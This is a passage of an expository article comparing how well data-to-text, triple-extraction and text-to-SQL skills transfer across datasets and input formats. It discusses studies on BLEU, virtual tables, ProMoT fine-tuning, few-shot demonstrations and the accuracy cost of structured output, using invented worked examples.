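| LogicNLG | A whole table | Something the reader could infer from the table, such as which country has won most often | 28,450 |

ToTTo was the source dataset and the other four were the targets. DART includes material from WebNLG and E2E, so similar results on these three targets are not independent confirmations. DART also draws on Wikipedia tables, as ToTTo does.

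Li and colleagues' shared format treats every input as a table. To convert triples, a program makes each object a cell and uses the relation as that cell's column header. A subject that is never the object of another triple becomes a cell without a header. The three Copper Kettle triples give this "virtual table":

| (no header) | food | area | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper Kettle | Thai | riverside | cheap |

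The program then reads the cells from left to right and puts tags around each cell and header. Attribute-value pairs are simpler to convert because the attribute becomes the header and the value becomes the cell.

In the other condition, each dataset kept a format from earlier work. The one for triples came from *UNIFIEDSKG* (2022), a project that converted 21 tasks on structured data to plain text. Here are the formats with invented content and simplified tags:

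```
Training table (ToTTo)
[cell] 1987 [header] year opened [/header] [/cell]

Triples, older format
Copper Kettle : food : Thai | Copper Kettle : area : riverside

Triples, shared format
[cell] Copper Kettle [/cell]
[cell] Thai [header] food [/header] [/cell]
[cell] riverside [header] area [/header] [/cell]

Pairs, older format
name[Copper Kettle], food[Thai], area[riverside]

Pairs, shared format
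[cell] Copper Kettle [header] name [/header] [/cell]
[cell] Thai [header] food [/header] [/cell]
```

ToTTo's own format differs from the shared one only in the names of two title tags, so the two conditions had almost identical training and differed mainly at test time.

The virtual table can lose information. Suppose the Copper Kettle's owner is Ana Ruiz and Ana Ruiz's birthplace is Lisbon. In the shared format, "Lisbon" is a cell under "birthplace", but nothing records whose birthplace it is. A model can guess that it is Ruiz's, since restaurants don't have birthplaces, but it couldn't if the triples named two people. In one output that Li and colleagues print, the model with the shared format wrongly attributes a musician's place of death to a politician, even after 128 target examples. The model with the older format made the same mistake after eight examples but not after 128. This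 is only one case, and the scores suggest that such losses are rare or do little harm.

### What BLEU counts

Li and colleagues' main measure was BLEU, which compares a model's text with one or more human-written references. It counts the runs of one, two, three and four words in the output that also occur in a reference. If p1 to p4 are the shares of runs that match, then

BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4).

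B is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 - r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Researchers usually pool the counts over the whole test set and multiply the final score by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The Copper Kettle is a cheap Thai restaurant by the river". These are the scores of two invented outputs:

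| Output | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Copper Kettle is a riverside restaurant serving cheap Thai food | 8/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 42 |
| The Copper Kettle is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 70 |

The first output is true and the second is false, but the second gets a much higher BLEU score because it differs from the reference by only one word. Using several references helps because a true sentence is more likely to match one of them. Even then, BLEU measures wording, so a factual error lowers the score only when it changes the words.

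### The same training, tested in two formats

These are the BLEU scores of the model that had trained on ToTTo and had seen nothing from the target datasets:

| Target | No training | Older format | Shared format | Recovered share, older format | Recovered share, shared format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 0.3 | 18.9 | 31.5 | 38% | 65% |
| WebNLG | 0.2 | 31.3 | 37.7 | 54% | 64% |
| E2E | 0.0 | 12.1 | 22.6 | 29% | 54% |

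The recovered shares use T5-base trained on the full target dataset as the target baseline, so they aren't comparable with the shares for prompting. Training on tables recovered 29% to 54% of the possible gain even with an unfamiliar format, so part of the skill carried over. Matching the format added another 11 to 26 percentage points. On every dataset, this was less than the share recovered with the unfamiliar format, much less on WebNLG but only slightly less on E2E.

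Because the source data were the same, the second effect must come from the way the test inputs were written. The model probably did worse because it hadn't trained on the format it was tested in, rather than because the shared format is easier to read. When Li and colleagues trained and tested T5-base in the same format on the full target datasets, it scored 48.6 on DART with the shared format and 49.0 with the older one, and the differences on WebNLG and E2E were just as small.

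The gap in BLEU also reflects missing facts. In one printed example with five triples, the model using the older format expressed only one fact after eight target examples, while the model using the shared format covered most of the people, places and genres. On DART without any target examples, the model using the older format produced text that needed about one edit for every word in the reference, which is as many as a blank output would need.

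Li and colleagues asked three annotators to compare the two models' outputs for 50 WebNLG inputs, again after eight target examples. All three agreed on only 21 inputs, and they preferred the shared format on 15 of those. A majority preferred it in about three quarters of the comparisons. The sample is small and agreement was low, but the result is consistent with the BLEU scores.

On WebNLG, the shared format raised BLEU by 11.3 points on "unseen" categories but by only 1.8 on "seen" ones. Li and colleagues highlight the unseen categories, but these labels refer to whether a category appears in WebNLG's training set, which neither model had used. Both groups were equally new to the models, so the difference must come from something else about the categories, such as their subject matter or the shape of their graphs.

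A shared format also reduced the number of target examples needed. Li and colleagues reversed the direction, moving from WebNLG triples to ToTTo tables, and found that a model with the shared format and eight table examples did nearly as well as one with different formats and 128 table examples. They scored this test with PARENT, which compares the output with both the table and the reference.

### When the format brings the wrong task

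The exception was LogicNLG, where the shared format scored slightly higher without target examples, 8.9 to 7.8 on a version of BLEU that counts runs of up to three words. The older format did better with eight examples, and the shared format overtook it only with 128.

The task in ToTTo is to describe table cells, whereas in LogicNLG it is to state a conclusion drawn from them. One test table lists the number of golf championships won by players from each country. After eight examples, the model with the shared format listed the countries and their totals, while the model with the older format wrote that the United States had the most winners, which is the kind of conclusion LogicNLG requires. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared format transferred the old task too well, and that the model kept describing cells because the input looked like input for a description task.

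This explanation fits the timing. Without examples, neither model had any indication that LogicNLG requires an inference, so neither had an advantage. Eight examples may have been enough for a model to associate a new format with a new task, but not to replace the task it already associated with a familiar format. However, the older LogicNLG format also differs in presenting the table in near-English, with phrases such as "In row 1, the Year is 2014". This may have helped T5-base when it was given a few examples, regardless of what it had learned from ToTTo.

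The higher score doesn't mean that the inferences were right. Another table lists players drafted by an American football team. The model with the shared format named nearly all of them and said that they had played for the team that season. The model with the older format wrote that four players were defensive tackles, but the table gives that position for only one of them. This model had learned the style of LogicNLG's sentences, which raises BLEU scores, but couldn't make the inferences reliably. Li and colleagues also used an automatic test of logical correctness, but its highest score, 85.1, went to T5-base with no training, so the test can't show whether the inferences were right.

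A newer experiment shows that a matching format isn't enough when the target task is harder than the source task. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) rewrote WebNLG's triples as JSON, CSV and Markdown, the formats of their five target domains. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the rewritten data and had GPT-5.1 count the errors in each output, so the scores did not depend on the wording of a reference text.

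| Average errors per output | 1.7B before | 1.7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of Wikidata entries | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Ice hockey reports | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Weather forecasts | 6.10 | 16.66 | 2.53 | 1.86 |
| Phone specifications | 1.22 | 2.16 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Chart captions | 2.11 | 2.61 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

The small model improved only on Wikidata entries, where the task is closest to WebNLG's. It did far worse on weather forecasts, which required it to summarise thousands of tokens of data when it had been trained on texts about a handful of triples. The large model improved everywhere except on phones. Song and colleagues suspect that it already contained a lot of information about phones and that training on WebNLG had made it follow the input too closely. They didn't train a version with mismatched formats, so we can't tell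 how much of the large model's improvement came from matching the formats.

### How fine-tuning ties a skill to a format

A model that learns to describe tables usually doesn't learn the description and the tags separately, though in principle it could. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) give a reason in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, where the answer is always "True" or "False". They then tested it on trivia questions, with one demonstration in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its translations from English into German were also "True" or "False".

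To find out when the model learned the format, they compared gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a batch of training examples would push the model's weights. They computed it once with RTE's real labels (g) and once with the labels shuffled (g_format). The shuffled data still show that the answer is "True" or "False" but carry no information about which sentence pairs get which answer. This is the random-label test again, applied to training instead of a prompt. The similarity of the two directions is

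cos(g, g_format) = (g · g_format) / (|g| × |g_format|),

which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

At the start of training the value was close to 1, so nearly all of the initial push came from the format. By step 400 it had fallen to about 0.2. Almost every answer was then "True" or "False", so the model had learned the format and mostly still had to learn how to judge the sentences.

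If training teaches the format first, a small removable component might learn it before the model itself changes. ProMoT, a two-stage method from Wang and colleagues, uses this idea. They first freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input. They then freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it attached. When the model does a task in another format, they remove the soft prompt.

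The method kept far more of the model's other abilities. These scores are for prompts with four demonstrations:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Before | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Trivia questions | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 |
| RTE | News summaries | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English to French | English to German | 8.8 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| English to French | English to Romanian | 3.9 | 0.4 | 17.8 |

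The translation results are the most informative. Standard fine-tuning on French nearly destroyed the model's ability to translate into German and Romanian, while ProMoT greatly improved it. Training on French therefore taught the model something useful for translation in general, but after standard fine-tuning it couldn't apply this to other output languages. The order of the training stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together on RTE, accuracy on trivia questions with one demonstration each was 0.8%, compared with 17.6% for ProMoT.

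ProMoT isn't a complete remedy, since the model still translated worse after training on RTE than before. The evidence also concerns the form of the output, whereas Li and colleagues changed the form of the input. RTE's only outputs are "True" and "False", while ToTTo's sentences vary much more, so the format may have dominated less at the start of training on ToTTo.

*UNIFIEDSKG* provides more direct evidence about inputs. It trained T5-large on structured data in one order and tested it with the order reversed. On DART, the reversal reduced BLEU from 51.7 to 48.5, although the order of triples has no meaning. On a dialogue dataset where the list of possible settings had always come in the same order, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 13.6%. The model apparently relied on the order when it was constant in training.

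### Pairs and triples in prompts

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't tie a skill to a format in this way. In *Exploring the impact of data representation on neural data-to-text generation*, Howcroft, Watson and colleagues (2024) found that the input format had almost no effect, though they had expected it to matter. They wrote the inputs of both E2E and WebNLG as attribute-value pairs and as triples, and gave them to GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without demonstrations. They also trained a small purpose-built model separately on each format.

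| BLEU | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| E2E, GPT-4o | 41.6 | 39.8 |
| E2E, Llama 3 | 35.8 | 35.2 |
| E2E, small trained model | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| WebNLG, GPT-4o | 47.0 | 47.8 |
| WebNLG, Llama 3 | 45.2 | 45.7 |
| WebNLG, small trained model | 30.2 | 30.3 |

Participants also rated the texts for 48 inputs from each dataset. On WebNLG, GPT-4o's texts scored 6.33 for fluency with pairs and 6.32 with triples on a seven-point scale, and participants found 93% of the input facts in them with either format. None of the fluency differences between formats was statistically significant.

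These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' experiment. The small model was always tested on the format it was trained on, and T5-base did equally well with either format under that condition. The pretraining data for GPT-4o and Llama 3 presumably included many examples of both notations. The inputs were also short and clearly labelled, unlike the long tables and sets of 200 triples where layout affected recent models' performance.

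Without demonstrations, however, the prompt contains no other format for the test item to match or differ from. The direct counterpart of Li and colleagues' experiment would put descriptions of tables in the prompt and then ask for a description of triples. Howcroft and colleagues didn't test this, and the main few-shot studies of DART and WebNLG take their demonstrations from the same dataset as the test items, in the same format.

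Those studies do show that demonstrations can help a great deal. In *What Makes Data-to-Text Generation Hard for Pretrained Language Models?*, Keymanesh, Benton and Dredze (2022) tested GPT2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, on DART. Copying the triples scored 4.5 BLEU. GPT2-XL scored 13.3 without demonstrations, 26.7 with three, and 33.4 with a soft prompt trained on all of DART. A fine-tuned T5-large scored 48.3.

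The choice of demonstrations also mattered. In *UNIFIEDSKG*, Codex (an OpenAI model trained on code) scored 36.5 on DART with random demonstrations and 42.1 with demonstrations whose triples were most similar to the test item's. Similar triples tend to share relations, so the model could reuse a demonstration's sentence and change the names. Doing so would be closer to filling in a template than to learning how to describe data, and demonstrations from another dataset would have fewer sentences it could reuse.

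Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, brought this comparison up to date in October 2026. They put three similar demonstrations in each prompt and compared four recent models with a fine-tuned T5-large:

| BLEU | WebNLG 2017 | WebNLG 2020 | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 58.6 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.7 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
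| Granite 4.2 30B | 52.9 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.9 | 52.1 | 41.8 |

The fourth model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 55.5 and 54.0 on the two versions of WebNLG. In trials with GPT-5 mini and a small Gemma 4 model, scores rose with up to three demonstrations and fell with more.

An unexplained format could still cause errors in 2026. Priyanka and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini triples that used single letters to mark the subject, relation and object, with only the instruction "Generate text from graph". The model often took these letters for names and wrote about a "resource H". It also added comments on its own answer. A longer instruction that explained the markers and forbade commentary removed these errors. A sentence of instructions could therefore convey some of what demonstrations teach in such a task equally well, as with the answer format in arithmetic.

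### Matching the references and getting the facts right

The fine-tuned T5-large had higher BLEU scores than the prompted models on two of the three datasets, but its WebNLG 2017 outputs were judged less faithful to the triples. Priyanka and colleagues had two language models judge whether each output contained unsupported facts, altered names or wrong relations. The judges found such errors in 12% to 18% of T5-large's outputs, compared with 2% to 10% for the prompted models. By the stricter judge's count, T5-large's error rate rose from 8% for inputs of one or two triples to 26% for four or more.

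The judges probably exaggerated the advantage of prompting. One researcher annotated T5-large's and Nemotron's outputs for the same 110 inputs, and a second reviewed the disputed cases. They found problems in 14 of T5-large's outputs and nine of Nemotron's, a difference that could be due to chance. T5-large altered names or got relations wrong in ten outputs, which Nemotron never did. All nine of Nemotron's problems were plausible additions that the triples didn't support, and the judges missed nearly all of them. But T5-large also left out at least one fact in 11 outputs, and Nemotron did so in only one.

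A model's BLEU score is higher when it phrases things as the dataset's writers do, and that phrasing is a dataset convention. In Howcroft and colleagues' results on E2E, the small trained model had the highest BLEU, 47.4 with pairs, because it had learned to write like the dataset's writers. But participants rated its texts less fluent than GPT-4o's and found fewer of the facts in them, 90% compared with 96%.

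Axelsson and Skantze (2023) had already reported the same pattern in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*. On WebNLG 2020, ChatGPT without demonstrations scored 42.4 BLEU, while the best system in the original competition scored 53.9. Their METEOR scores were almost equal, at 0.409 for ChatGPT and 0.417 for the best system. METEOR compares word stems and tolerates differences in word order better than BLEU does, so ChatGPT was evidently using most of the expected words in a different order or with different endings.

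A cross-dataset test scored with BLEU will therefore tend to underestimate transfer, because only demonstrations from the target dataset show its preferred phrasing as well as the task. Even a source demonstration that taught the task perfectly would get a recovered share below 100%. Phrasing may explain some of what Li and colleagues' model failed to recover on WebNLG and E2E, since it had learned its phrasing from ToTTo. This objection applies less to the gap between the two formats, because both models had learned the same phrasing.

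### Test data seen in pretraining

WebNLG and E2E have been public since 2017, so a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on their inputs together with the reference texts. Howcroft and colleagues suspect that this influenced their results, and Axelsson and Skantze raise the same concern about ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published the training data for the model used in either study, so outsiders can't check.

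Such exposure may inflate scores and also hide a real difference between formats. If GPT-4o reproduces a memorised E2E sentence about a restaurant, it will score well however the input is written. Howcroft and colleagues' finding of no effect is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on new data would be.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 both had slightly higher BLEU scores on each dataset in its original format, pairs for E2E and triples for WebNLG, as we would expect if they had seen the published files. But the small model, which had no pretraining, showed the same tendency. The original format may just suit the data a little better, or the differences may be noise.

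Earlier exposure to the test datasets is a less likely explanation for the gap Li and colleagues found. Both conditions started from the same pretrained model, which scored almost zero on the target datasets before it was trained on ToTTo. Any published copies of WebNLG and E2E would have contained triples and pairs, not virtual tables, so memorising them should have helped more with the older formats.

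Even when a test input is entirely new, a model may have learned the facts in it during training. Axelsson and Skantze took new sets of triples about people from Wikidata, a public database, and made two altered copies of each, one with invented names and one with false statements. Both copies kept the structure of the original triples. The quality of ChatGPT's text depended significantly on whether it had already learned the facts, so it was not relying only on the triples in the prompt. A test with invented names would better isolate how well it can turn an unfamiliar input into text.

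## Extracting triples from text

Turning a sentence into triples is the reverse of describing them. The model now has to write the structured format itself, which makes its format errors visible. Take the invented sentence "The Copper Kettle, a Thai restaurant by the river, belongs to Ana Ruiz". Here are a reference answer and three outputs that fail in different ways:

```
Reference
[["Copper Kettle", "food", "Thai"],
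 ["Copper Kettle", "area", "riverside"],
 ["Copper Kettle", "owner", "Ana Ruiz"]]

Malformed list
[["Copper Kettle", "food", "Thai"], ["Copper Kettle", "area"

Well-formed list with a wrong fact
[["Copper Kettle", "food", "Italian"],
 ["Copper Kettle", "area", "riverside"],
 ["Copper Kettle", "owner", "Ana Ruiz"]]

Correct facts under other relation names
[["Copper Kettle", "cuisine", "Thai"],
 ["Copper Kettle", "location", "riverside"],
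 ["Copper Kettle", "owned by", "Ana Ruiz"]]
```

The usual score is triple F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of output triples that exactly match a reference triple, FP is the number that match none, and FN is the number of reference triples the model missed. The list with the wrong food has two matches, one false triple and one missed triple, so it scores 0.67. Every triple in the last list is true, but the list scores 0 because none of its relation names match those in the reference.

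A malformed list scores 0 if the program can't read it. In *Fine-Tuning vs. Prompting*, Ghanem and Cruz (2024) replaced such outputs with an empty list. A format error then looks as if the model had omitted every fact, and any false facts in the broken text aren't counted.

### Examples from WebNLG and KELM-sub

In a later study, *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), Ghanem and Cruz tested models on two datasets, with examples from either one in the prompt. The first was WebNLG, this time with its texts as the input and its triples as the reference. The second, KELM-sub, comes from a corpus of synthetic text generated from Wikidata triples. They tested the base model Mistral 7B and a version they had fine-tuned on WebNLG's training set. Neither was trained on KELM-sub. Each prompt contained an instruction and either no examples, seven from WebNLG, or six from KELM-sub.

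| Model | Examples in the prompt | Triple F1 on WebNLG | Triple F1 on KELM-sub | Exact graphs, WebNLG | Exact graphs, KELM-sub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3.3 | Not reported | 2.3% | Not reported |
| Original | WebNLG | 28.4 | 11.4 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Original | KELM-sub | 12.5 | 31.1 | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| Fine-tuned on WebNLG | None | 44.1 | 8.6 | 31.9% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuned on WebNLG | WebNLG | 49.1 | 9.9 | 34.7% | 2.9% |
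| Fine-tuned on WebNLG | KELM-sub | 47.5 | 17.7 | 31.4% | 4.0% |

On WebNLG, KELM-sub examples recovered 36% of the original model's gain in triple F1 and 32% of its gain in exact graphs, in which all the triples for a text match the reference. The same share cannot be calculated for WebNLG examples on KELM-sub, because the study has no result for the original model on KELM-sub without examples.

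Format probably accounts for some of the 36%, but Ghanem and Cruz don't report how many outputs were malformed, so we can't separate the effect of format from better extraction.

### The same fact under another name

Strict matching also makes the recovered share too low. The two datasets have different relation types and name some of the same relations differently, which Ghanem and Cruz give as the reason for the fine-tuned model's poor scores on KELM-sub. A model that follows its examples will use their relation names, and the scoring program will mark those names wrong wherever the other dataset uses different ones. Suppose the datasets use the same names for only 40% of the facts in the test texts. A model that extracted every fact perfectly, using the names in its examples, would get a triple F1 of 0.40. So a low score after a change of dataset is weak evidence that the task didn't transfer.

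Ghanem and Cruz added a more lenient measure that allows for synonyms. It uses BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's numerical representations of their words, and accepts a graph if its similarity to the reference is above 95%. For a footballer, the measure correctly accepts "plays for" in place of "member of sports team".

Strict matching rejects some true triples, but the lenient measure can also err by accepting some false ones. In one example, the reference says that the company Mitie has its headquarters in Bristol and is listed on the London Stock Exchange. The model wrote that Mitie was founded in Bristol, left out the stock exchange and added a country of foundation. This graph scored 95.95% and counted as a match.

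With KELM-sub examples and KELM-sub texts, the two models were much closer on the lenient measure than on triple F1. The original model's triple F1 was 31.1 and the fine-tuned model's was 17.7, but 38.9% of the original model's graphs passed the lenient test, compared with 36.2% of the fine-tuned model's. Ghanem and Cruz conclude that fine-tuning on WebNLG made the model generalise less well. The lenient scores suggest a narrower problem, that the fine-tuned model could still find many of the facts but kept using WebNLG's names for them. This would resemble the way fine-tuning tied T5-base's skill at describing tables to one format.

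For the original model on WebNLG, however, the lenient measure makes transfer look worse. Its graphs passed 33.3% of the time without examples, 51.9% with WebNLG examples and only 26.9% with KELM-sub examples, a recovered share of minus 34%. Different relation names can't fully explain this, since the measure was meant to allow for them.

### How much to extract

The rates of hallucination and omission suggest what else went wrong. Ghanem and Cruz find the shortest series of edits that would turn the model's graph into the reference. They count a surplus element as a hallucination and a missing one as an omission. These are the results for the original model:

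| Examples | Test texts | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WebNLG | 20.4% | 31.3% |
| WebNLG | WebNLG | 17.9% | 21.1% |
| KELM-sub | WebNLG | 61.2% | 7.6% |
| KELM-sub | KELM-sub | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| WebNLG | KELM-sub | 6.7% | 61.1% |

The two error rates are almost reversed between the two crossed conditions. If an output triple differs from a reference triple only in its relation name, the shortest edit is to replace it, which counts as neither error. The two rates therefore mostly reflect whether the model wrote too many triples or too few. It wrote too many for WebNLG when given KELM-sub examples, and too few for KELM-sub when given WebNLG examples. The model seems to have learned from the examples how much of a text to turn into triples, which is a dataset convention. The study describes methods for counting both graphs and individual triples, so it isn't clear which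 the percentages refer to, but the reversal is too large for this to matter.

In a second study, *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction*, Mihindukulasooriya, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern even though each test prompt listed 100 permitted relation names. They used Llama 3.3 70B with two datasets. SynthIE consists of Wikidata triples and synthetic text that an OpenAI model wrote from them, and REBEL consists of Wikipedia abstracts that a program matched to Wikidata triples. An optimiser used one dataset to improve the instructions and choose demonstrations, and the researchers tested the resulting prompt on both datasets.

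| Test set | Requested output | Starting prompt | Prompt from the other dataset | Prompt from the same dataset | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthIE | Triples | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.72 | -44% |
| SynthIE | Entities, relations and triples | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 13% |
| REBEL | Triples | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 20% |
| REBEL | Entities, relations and triples | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 18% |

The scores are triple F1 rounded to two decimals, so the recovered shares are rough. Still, very little of the gain carried over in any row. The instructions changed along with the demonstrations, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of using examples from another dataset. But the printed instructions describe the task generically and would suit either dataset, so the demonstrations more likely caused the difference.

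Precision (the share of output triples that are right) and recall (the share of reference triples that the model found) show where the loss came from. When Llama had to output only triples, the REBEL prompt had the same precision on SynthIE as SynthIE's own prompt, 0.73, but its recall was 0.52, compared with 0.60 for the starting prompt and 0.73 for SynthIE's own. On REBEL, the SynthIE prompt raised recall from 0.29 to 0.37, slightly above REBEL's own prompt, but lowered precision from 0.24 to 0.22. Apparently, the REBEL prompt made Llama extract too few triples for SynthIE, and the SynthIE prompt made it extract too many for REBEL.

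The prompts conveyed information specific to the dataset, so they transferred much better between models than between datasets. On SynthIE, for example, DeepSeek-V3 reached a triple F1 of 0.76 with a prompt that Llama had produced from that dataset, and 0.73 with its own prompt.

Reference triples can also be wrong, as seems to be the case in a SynthIE example that Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues print. The text describes Gabriel Maura as the father of Antonio Maura, and the reference triple is (Gabriel Maura, father, Antonio Maura). In Wikidata, "father" points from child to parent, so the triple means that Antonio was Gabriel's father, which is historically correct but contradicts the text. A model that followed both the text and Wikidata's convention would output (Antonio Maura, father, Gabriel Maura) and lose a point.

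### Choosing a relation from a list

Relation classification avoids some of these problems. The prompt marks two entities in a sentence, and the model decides which of a few given relations holds between them, if any. It doesn't have to choose how many triples to write or what to call the relations.

*Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) tested this on two benchmarks, FS-TACRED and part of FS-FewRel. Each test item comes with five candidate relations and one example of each. In at least 95% of the items, none of the five relations holds, and the F1 scores count only relations that do hold. When the models had to choose among all five in a single prompt, they sometimes misspelled or invented a relation, especially the smaller ones, so Chakma and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each relation.

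They then added four or nine examples to the original one. Some were paraphrases of it by the model, some were new sentences that the model made up, and some came from a large crawl of the web. These are results on FS-TACRED:

| Added examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 35.4 |
| Four paraphrases | 13.5 | 31.2 |
| Nine varied web sentences | 25.7 | 35.8 |
| Best mixture of made-up and web sentences | 27.6 | 39.4 |

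The paraphrases raised precision slightly for the smaller model but cut its recall from 17.8% to 8.6%. The model may have treated the wording of the examples as part of the relation and rejected sentences that expressed it differently. The web sentences came from outside the benchmark and were chosen because they shared a grammatical and semantic pattern with the original example. They helped the smaller model, so examples from outside the target dataset can be useful when they show the same relation in varied wording. But every prompt also kept one example from the benchmark, which could have shown the model the benchmark's conventions.

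More examples didn't help every model. None of the methods improved Gemma3-12B's results on either benchmark, and several made them worse. FewRel is a limited test of whether the method generalises, because Chakma and colleagues used only six of its relations, chosen for having entity types compatible with those in TACRED.

Training on many datasets may teach a model to learn a new set of relations from its prompt. In *Meta In-Context Learning Makes Large Language Models Better*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 12 relation datasets, including WebNLG, with several examples in each training prompt. They removed from the training data any relation names that also occurred in the test sets, then tested the models on FewRel and another unseen dataset. The tuned models matched or beat earlier methods, and the improvement required a varied set of training datasets. Li, Wang and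 colleagues think the models used prior knowledge of what relation names mean. By contrast, fine-tuning on WebNLG alone seems to have limited Mistral to one set of relation names.

### Filling in a table

In some extraction tasks, the model can follow the format and still lack a necessary skill. In *Text-Tuple-Table*, Deng, Chan and colleagues (2024) built the LiveSum dataset from commentaries on 3,771 football matches. The model reads about 1,250 words of commentary and fills in a table with the number of goals, shots, fouls and five other kinds of event. It has to recognise different descriptions of the same kind of event, avoid counting one event twice and add up the events of each kind.

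Examples did not consistently help. GPT-3.5 filled in 57.3% of the cells wrongly without examples and 61.9% with one. GPT-4o's error rate was 44.8% without examples, 44.3% with one and 48.6% with five. Its lowest error rate, 40.4%, came from asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples. The exception was shots and fouls, the hardest events to count, where five examples combined with step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's error rate from 78.1% to 72.9%.

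Deng and colleagues suspect that the models didn't learn the task from the examples and were sometimes misled by them. A completed table shows which cells to fill but not how to count, and the models could already fill in the easy cells. GPT-4o made almost no errors on goals and red cards, with or without examples.

Splitting the task into steps helped much more than examples did. In Deng and colleagues' method, the model first lists the relevant events as short tuples, then writes code to combine them, and finally produces the table. Without any demonstrations, the method reduced GPT-4's error rate from 46.3% to 25.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 48.3% to 14.0%.

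### The accuracy cost of structured output

Requiring a structured format can itself make a model worse at a task. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers either in any form or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They accepted correct answers even when the format was wrong, so formatting errors should explain little of any loss in accuracy. For mathematics they used a language model as the judge, because their first scoring program missed correct answers in structured outputs and overstated the average loss as 10.1 points instead of 6.6.

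All six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, did worse on average with a required format. The average loss ranged from 0.9 points for Olmo 3.1 32B to 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues also tried constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format:

| Condition, averaged over the six open-weight models | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format required | Not applicable | 61.5% |
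| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Enforcing the format made far more outputs valid, but the models solved slightly fewer problems. If an experimenter had accepted only valid outputs, enforcement would probably have looked like a large improvement. Most of the drop in solved problems already occurred when the prompt only asked for a format, so blocking tokens can't be the main cause.

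Qwen3-32B still lost accuracy when the prompt included demonstrations. Averaged over the three kinds of problem and four formats, its accuracy fell by 4.9 points with a formal description of the format in the prompt, 7.0 points with two examples instead, and 5.6 points with both. Examples that teach a model a format may therefore also lower its accuracy, and a score that gives credit for readable answers can obscure this loss.

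Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when the prompt only requested a format, and on average they did slightly better. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. When the format was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics in XML fell by 59 points, because it produced valid XML but filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution.

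The open-weight models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they first answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format. Reasoning before the final output also helped on most problems. Lee and colleagues point out that accuracy may fall less on simpler extraction tasks than it did on their problems. Naming the owner of the Copper Kettle requires no reasoning, so writing it as a triple may reduce accuracy only slightly. A LiveSum table requires a lot of counting before the model can write the first cell.

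## Writing database queries for unfamiliar databases

A model extracting triples can lose points by choosing the wrong name for a relation, but in text-to-SQL the prompt supplies the names. The model reads a question and a schema, which lists a database's tables and their columns, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. SQL changes little between databases and is common in pretraining data, but the tables, columns and values differ. A model can therefore be good at SQL and still fail because it lacks information about the data.

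Researchers usually score the model's query by running it. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which that query returns the same result as a reference query. Unlike BLEU, it doesn't require the model to match the reference's wording. But a wrong query can return the right result by luck. If a question asks for cheap Thai restaurants and every Thai restaurant in the database is cheap, a query that ignores price still returns the right rows.

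### One question with two kinds of demonstration

Suppose the test database is a restaurant guide that stores cuisines as two-letter codes and prices as numbers from 1 (cheap) to 3. Here are an invented question about it and two invented demonstrations:

```
Test database
restaurant (id, name, cuisine, price, area_id)
area (area_id, label)

Test question: How many cheap Thai restaurants are there in each area?
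select t2.label, count(*)
from restaurant as t1 join area as t2 on t1.area_id = t2.area_id
where t1.cuisine = 'TH' and t1.price = 1
group by t2.label;

Demonstration from a library's database
Question: How many overdue loans does each branch have?
select t2.name, count(*)
from loan as t1 join branch as t2 on t1.branch_id = t2.branch_id
where t1.status = 'overdue'
group by t2.name;

Demonstration from the restaurant database
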